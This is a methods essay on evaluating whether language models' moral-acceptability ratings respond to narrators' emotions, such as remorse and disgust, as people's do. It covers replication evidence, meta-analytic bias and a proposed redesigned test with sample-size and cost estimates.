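Whether remorse should change a rating depends on what the rating measures. Remorse can reduce blame without making the act permissible, and it cannot create an entitlement. GPT-OSS-20B was therefore wrong to rate unreasonable claims, such as the cheating partner's claim to a dinner, higher when the speaker felt remorse. The timing of the remorse also matters. "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" describes someone who goes ahead despite misgivings, not someone who regrets the purchase a year later.

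A model can also be at fault for failing to respond to emotions that are relevant. Saim and Jiang cite an earlier finding by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that models overlooked emotional cues people used to judge everyday dilemmas. A test that only added irrelevant emotions would make such a model look good, because its judgments wouldn't change.

GPT-5.1, with its small average shifts, might seem to be an example, but Saim and Jiang's figures suggest otherwise. Its mean shift for the six negative emotions was −0.24, and without remorse it was −0.47. If GPT-5.1 had used each emotion equally often when it rewrote the situations, the mean shift for remorse alone would be

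$$6 \times (-0.24) - 5 \times (-0.47) = +0.91.$$

The estimate falls if remorse appeared more often than the others, but it stays positive unless remorse made up nearly half of the cases. The same calculation gives +0.83 for Gemini-3-Flash. Emotion therefore affects both models' judgments, but each model seems to treat remorse very differently from the other negative emotions, a difference the average doesn't show.

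That doesn't settle whether a rise of 0.9 points is the right amount. An evaluator could learn more by testing the same emotion word with pairs of questions, one where the word is relevant, such as how much to blame the narrator, and one where it is irrelevant, such as whether the narrator is owed a dinner. The word should change the answer of a model with good judgment only on the first question.

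### When "misaligned" is justified

An evaluator needs to state a standard before calling a difference misalignment. The claim could be that the model differs from these annotators, that it differs from what experts would say, or that it is swayed by something irrelevant. The manipulation also has to match the standard. A comparison with people requires that people and the model face the same change under the same instructions, while a test of consistency requires a control that adds equally long but neutral text. The difference must be too large to be explained by chance or by the wording of one prompt, and the evaluator has to explain why the difference matters for the model's intended use.

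Saim and Jiang's comparison with people meets only some of these conditions. The difference is reliable for Qwen-3-8B, at least with the one prompt they used. But the models may not have had the same instructions as the annotators, and the paper gives no reason to prefer the annotators' response. The reversals in the ETHICS cases are better grounds for criticism, because a model that favours the less reasonable claim would give bad advice, but they show misalignment with the answer key rather than with the annotators. The evidence for a difference from people is much stronger for the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found, though calling that bias a fault still requires an argument that the models are too reluctant to act.

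Shaw and colleagues found a stronger example of inconsistency by giving models simple choices with a clearly better option, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant narratives made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to choose the option that followed the moral rule, by more than 30% on average compared with no narrative. An unrelated narrative should not affect whether someone helps an injured person, so this is clearly a fault. The fault may not be emotional, because neutral and pleasant narratives also made this model choose worse. We also can't tell whether the model differs from people here, because nobody gave people the same narratives and choices.

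## How should an evaluator choose and report a human reference?

An evaluator should start from a claim about the model and look for human experiments that tested the same thing, rather than starting from a famous effect. Published work can show which direction people's judgments move and roughly how far. The comparison itself needs new ratings from people who judge the same items as the model. In order, the steps are:

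1. State the claim, including whose emotion it concerns and what result would count against it.
2. Find human experiments that made the same change to the story or the judge.
3. Look up whether anyone has repeated those experiments.
4. Take the effect size from a registered or multi-lab replication if there is one, not from the original study.
5. Decide how large a difference between the model and people would matter.
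6. Collect new human ratings of the items that the model will judge.
7. Report the uncertainty in the human results and in the model's.

The claim "models respond to emotion differently from people" is too vague for the first step, because almost any experiment on emotion could seem relevant. A usable claim would be "when a story says that the narrator feels remorse, the model's rating of the act's acceptability rises by more than people's ratings do". This wording rules out the bitter-drink experiment, which changed the feelings of the person rating the act, and studies of criminal sentencing, which measured punishment instead of acceptability.

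### Looking up the replication record

The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) runs a free Replication Atlas, searchable by title or author. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the atlas covers more than 4,400 findings and quotes the passage that each outcome label is based on.

FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* is the atlas entry for the 2011 bitter-drink experiment by Eskine and colleagues. It lists one replication, by Ghelfi and colleagues, as "failed". That is enough reason for an evaluator not to use the original result as a target. But "1 failed" would look the same if the replication had involved 40 people in one laboratory instead of 1,137 people in 11 studies. The entry also gives no effect size, so it doesn't show that a small effect remains possible. An older FORRT collection does include statistical results, and it covered 1,239 original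 findings according to *The Replication Database* (2024).

The labels follow the replication authors' own account, and FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* warns that they are not an independent assessment of quality. The atlas includes only studies designed to replicate a particular earlier one, so a search could miss evidence such as Olatunji and colleagues' comparison of imitation vomit with ice water. FORRT also cautions that one failed replication does not prove the original finding false, because chance, a small sample or different materials could explain the failure.

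The search will often find no replication. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026), who work on the FORRT database, say that replicability is unknown for over 95% of psychological research. Even within the atlas, FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* lists 1,975 studies with no replication on record, 979 under successful replications, 770 under failed ones and 586 under mixed outcomes. These counts don't show how often findings replicate in general, because researchers choose which studies to repeat.

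### Original studies and their replications

Original studies tend to report effects that are too large. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers' findings replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the original direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, or d values of about 0.52 and 0.20. If an evaluator used 0.52 as the human standard, a model with an effect of 0.20 would seem too unresponsive, even if the true human effect were also 0.20.

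Some of this drop was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. The success rate also depended on how success was defined, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. An evaluator should therefore report the replication's estimate and interval, not just whether it succeeded.

The best replications are often registered reports, for which reviewers assess the design and analysis plan and the journal provisionally accepts the article before anyone knows the results. This prevents the journal from rejecting a study because of a null result, and makes it harder for researchers to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

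Registration can't guarantee that a study reaches its planned size. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) is a registered report with data from 27,502 people in 45 countries. For one of its two experiments, the researchers planned on 1,800 usable participants in each of three groups of countries. After exclusions they had 2,971 in the Western group, but only 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. The exclusion rules removed 81% of the whole sample, mostly because people already knew such dilemmas or failed an attention check.

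### How far meta-analyses overshoot

A meta-analysis of published studies includes many more participants than a typical original study, but it inherits the studies' biases. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, matched 17 meta-analyses with multi-lab replications on the same topics. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 17 pairs, and the meta-analyses' effects were on average about three times as large as the replications'. The 2020 published version covered 15 topics and found a similar ratio.

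Kvarven and colleagues suspected publication bias and selective reporting. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 15 pairs and concluded that bias was probably not the whole explanation. An extreme correction, which discarded every significant result in the expected direction, lowered the average effect in 13 meta-analyses from 0.39 to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the corrected estimate was still larger than the multi-lab one.

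Standardised materials may explain part of the remaining gap. One of the original experiments tested whether imagining a meeting with a British Muslim made non-Muslim British students more willing to meet Muslims in real life. In the multi-lab replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the group to imagine, although the sites were in nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varied. The studies in the meta-analysis had used whichever group suited the local setting. If this explanation is right, the multi-lab figure is accurate for one set of materials but may be too low for materials adapted to the participants.

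Lewis and colleagues also found that the two kinds of estimate were strongly correlated (r = 0.72), so meta-analyses are still informative. The line that best fits their 15 pairs is

$$d_{\text{multi-lab}} = -0.18 + 0.80 \times d_{\text{meta-analysis}}.$$

Salvo and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.30 for temporary disgust. From that estimate, the line predicts a multi-lab effect of 0.06, and dividing the estimate by three gives 0.10. Both are consistent with the near-zero results of the bitter-drink replications. With only 15 pairs, the line is a rough guide at best. It probably overcorrects Landy and Goodwin's estimate of 0.11, because their meta-analysis included 19 unpublished studies.

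An evaluator who has both a multi-lab estimate and a meta-analytic one should prefer the multi-lab estimate if its materials resemble the planned test. If only a meta-analysis exists, its average is better treated as a guess at the upper limit of the human effect than as a target.

### What published guidance asks for

Many evaluations of language models include no human comparison. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, 146 papers reported a human baseline and 305 did not. In a 2025 position paper, Wei and colleagues checked 115 human baselines against their own checklist and argued that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims comparing models with people.

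*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Reports should also give the human results, the conditions people worked under (such as the resources they could use) and any differences between the human test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' reports with the standard and found that they included many of these details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether.

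These requirements need adapting for moral judgment. A biology test has right answers, so participants' qualifications show how demanding the baseline is. There is no comparable qualification for answering a moral question, such as whether to buy a purebred puppy. The closest equivalents are participants' country, age, politics and religion, because these could affect their answers. The instructions also matter more, because a hint about the expected answer can change an opinion more easily than it can supply missing knowledge of biology.

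*Evaluation Cards* (2026), the newest guidance, also covers what evaluators do before they collect results, including an analysis plan, a pilot, calibrated baselines, and checks for whether the model has seen the test before or can tell it is being tested.

The analysis plan matters because an evaluator who can choose between analyses after seeing the results can also choose the conclusion. A recent dispute about intent is an example. Kupfer and coauthors found that people judge intentional violations much more harshly than accidental ones, and that this difference was about the same for harmful acts, such as stealing, as for disgusting ones, such as defecating in public. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes a close replication in which the effect of intent differed slightly between the two kinds of act. The researchers also found this in the original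 data when they reanalysed them with an ordinal model, which treats ratings as ordered categories and does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 6 to 7.

### Three candidate references

Incidental disgust is a poor target because the large replications found effects near zero, but it can still provide an upper limit on how far a model's ratings should move. The bitter-drink replications are compatible with an effect of up to 0.26 standard deviations compared with water, or about 0.4 points if human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If an unrelated disgusting passage moved a model's ratings by a full point, the model would be more easily swayed than those participants were. A model whose ratings did not move would be consistent with the human evidence, but this could be because it ignored emotion entirely. The comparison is also imperfect because the model reads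 about something disgusting, while the participants tasted it.

**The actor's remorse** is a better match because people and models can read the same sentence, but researchers have measured different outcomes. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* cites a meta-analysis by Proeve and Tudor in which remorse reduced punishment more for minor offences, such as cheating, than for serious ones, such as manslaughter. This is encouraging for a test about everyday situations. *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers' moral judgments* found no effect on punishment, but a look of shame did improve observers' opinion of the wrongdoer's moral sense. A sad look improved it about as much, so the improvement may not have depended on any admission of guilt.

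No multi-lab study appears to have measured how remorse changes people's ratings of an act's acceptability. An evaluator can expect remorse to raise these ratings, as it did for all four of Saim and Jiang's annotators, but can't say by how much. A rise in a model's ratings would be mild evidence that it responds to remorse as people do. If the model's ratings fell, the evaluator would need new human data before calling the model unusual.

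**The contrast between trolley cases** has the best evidence of the three. Through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, Bago and colleagues repeated experiments by Greene and colleagues on what makes people reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several. They tested whether it matters that the person acting has to use physical effort to kill the victim, which is called personal force. On a scale of 1 to 9, personal force lowered ratings of the sacrifice's acceptability by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones (d = 0.29, 0.38 and 0.51).

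The effect also appeared in a less familiar dilemma about a speedboat and people drowning at sea, with sizes between 0.27 and 0.59. Including people who already knew the trolley problem hardly changed the trolley results. Support was weaker for the prediction that personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. This pattern appeared in Western countries, but the Eastern results were inconclusive, so it is not a safe standard for people in general.

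In another large study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average, 81% would divert the trolley with a switch, 72% would divert it onto a side track that loops back, where it stops only because it hits the worker, and 51% would push the man off the footbridge. This order held in all 42 countries, although the percentages varied considerably. The visitors had chosen to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

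The order of approval, with using the switch above pushing, is a much better reference than the percentages. Only a small minority in Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment called pushing appropriate, compared with about half of the website's visitors. An evaluator would therefore need new data from a particular population to say whether a model that endorses pushing 30% of the time is too willing or too reluctant. But a model that rated pushing as acceptable as using the switch would fail to make a distinction that people made in every country sampled.

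If a model makes the distinction, it may only be repeating discussions of these famous cases from its training data. The evaluator should therefore write new dilemmas with the same structure and check that people respond to them as expected.

| Reference | Same change for people and model? | Evidence about people | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental disgust | Only roughly | Large replications with effects near zero | Upper limit only |
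| Actor's remorse | Yes | Smaller studies with varied outcomes | Direction only, for now |
| Personal force in dilemmas | Yes | 45 countries, d of about 0.3 to 0.6 | Strong for direction, fair for size |

Other moral findings have held up too, so the record of the disgust experiments is not typical of the field. Schweinsberg and coauthors (2015) had 25 research groups repeat ten effects on moral judgment before the original researchers published them. Six met every criterion for replication, one replicated with a smaller effect, one replicated only in the original culture, and two were not supported. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of omission bias, found that people saw harmful actions as more intentional and more clearly the cause of the outcome than harmful inaction, with effects between 0.21 and 0.58. This replication could help an evaluator interpret the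 stronger omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in models.

### The emotion test, redesigned

Saim and Jiang's question is worth asking again with a better human comparison. The redesigned test would measure whether naming the narrator's remorse or disgust changes a model's ratings by a different amount than it changes people's.

It would use 200 everyday situations, half of them from Saim and Jiang's collection and half newly written, to check whether a model behaves differently on material it may have seen in training. Each situation has four versions:

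- the original sentence
- the same sentence after a neutral phrase, such as "That morning"
- the same sentence after "Feeling remorse"
- the same sentence after "Feeling disgust"

Every situation appears with both emotions, so remorse isn't limited to acts that someone might regret. The wording avoids "out of disgust" because that phrase would give the narrator a motive. Some combinations will sound strange, and a few readers outside the study should remove any situation that stops making sense.

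Each person rates 40 different situations, ten in each of four versions, and never sees two versions of the same situation. The versions rotate across people so that every sentence gets the same number of ratings. The model sees one sentence per conversation. People could still notice that emotions keep appearing, so the researchers also analyse each person's first ten ratings separately.

People and models read the same request to rate how acceptable the act is from 1 to 7, with no mention of emotion and no request to compare versions. Each person sees one of 20 wordings with the same meaning, and each model sees all 20, so the result doesn't depend on a single prompt. Saim and Jiang set every model's temperature to 0.2 to make its answers more stable. The new test uses each model's default temperature, which is closer to what users normally see.

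To check that the test works, participants and models also rate ten short stories in which someone causes harm either on purpose or by accident. If participants do not judge deliberate harm more harshly, either the scale is faulty or they were not paying attention. A model's response to remorse will be hard to interpret if it fails the same check.

Before collecting data, the researchers register the analysis and the rules for excluding participants. The exclusion rules should be few, because Bago and colleagues reached nearly the same main conclusions with no exclusions as with 81% of the sample removed. The main result for each emotion is the model's shift minus the human shift, both measured from the neutral version. The plan also includes an ordinal analysis as a check and a correction for testing several models and two emotions.

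The researchers must also state in the plan how they will interpret each result. Suppose a difference of less than 0.3 points would not matter for the model's intended use. If an equivalence test with that margin succeeds, the researchers conclude that the model and people respond about equally. If the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above +0.3 or entirely below −0.3, they report a difference large enough to matter. They report any other result as inconclusive.

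### How large the test must be, and what it would cost

The sample size depends on how much people, situations and prompts vary, which nobody has measured well. As a planning guess, suppose that people's true average shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and that individual ratings add noise of 1.5 points. Suppose also that the gap between the model's shift and people's varies by 1.0 point across situations and by 0.2 across wordings. With 300 people, the squared standard error of the difference is

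$$\frac{0.8^2}{300} + \frac{2 \times 1.5^2}{300 \times 10} + \frac{1.0^2}{200} + \frac{0.2^2}{20} \approx 0.0106.$$

The four terms are for people, noise in their ratings, situations and wordings. The standard error is about 0.10, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 points. If a model matched people exactly, the test would have about an 80% chance of confirming the match, before any correction for multiple comparisons. If the true difference were 0.1 points, the chance would fall to about 60%.

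Nearly half of the total comes from the situations, so adding situations would help more than adding people. The guess about how much people vary could also be wrong. The ratings from Saim and Jiang's four annotators are consistent with a standard deviation as high as 1.74, which would increase the margin of error to about 0.27. A pilot with 40 people would give a better estimate of the standard deviation.

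Collecting the human ratings for this test might cost $900, or perhaps $1,200 with a recruitment platform's fees. The test needs 12,000 ratings of the main situations, ten times as many as Saim and Jiang collected. Each of 300 people would rate 50 short texts, including the ten check stories. This might take each person 12 minutes, and the estimate assumes pay of $15 an hour. Each model would have to give 16,000 short answers to the main situations. Writing and checking the materials would probably take more of the researchers' time than collecting the ratings.

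The objection is stronger for other designs. Covering ten countries would multiply recruitment costs and require translation. Recruiting people in person to keep out answers written by language models would cost more than an online survey. A test of incidental disgust would need thousands of people, so most evaluators would do better to use the published upper limit.

Researchers can spread the cost of collecting human ratings by sharing one set and using it to test many models, because people's moral judgments probably change more slowly than the models on the market. Publishing the whole set would let future models train on the answers, so researchers should keep some situations private.

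An evaluator who can't afford a human sample can still test whether an irrelevant phrase changes a model's answers, as long as the report makes no claim about people. STREAM allows evaluations without a human baseline if the report explains why there is none and offers another point of comparison.
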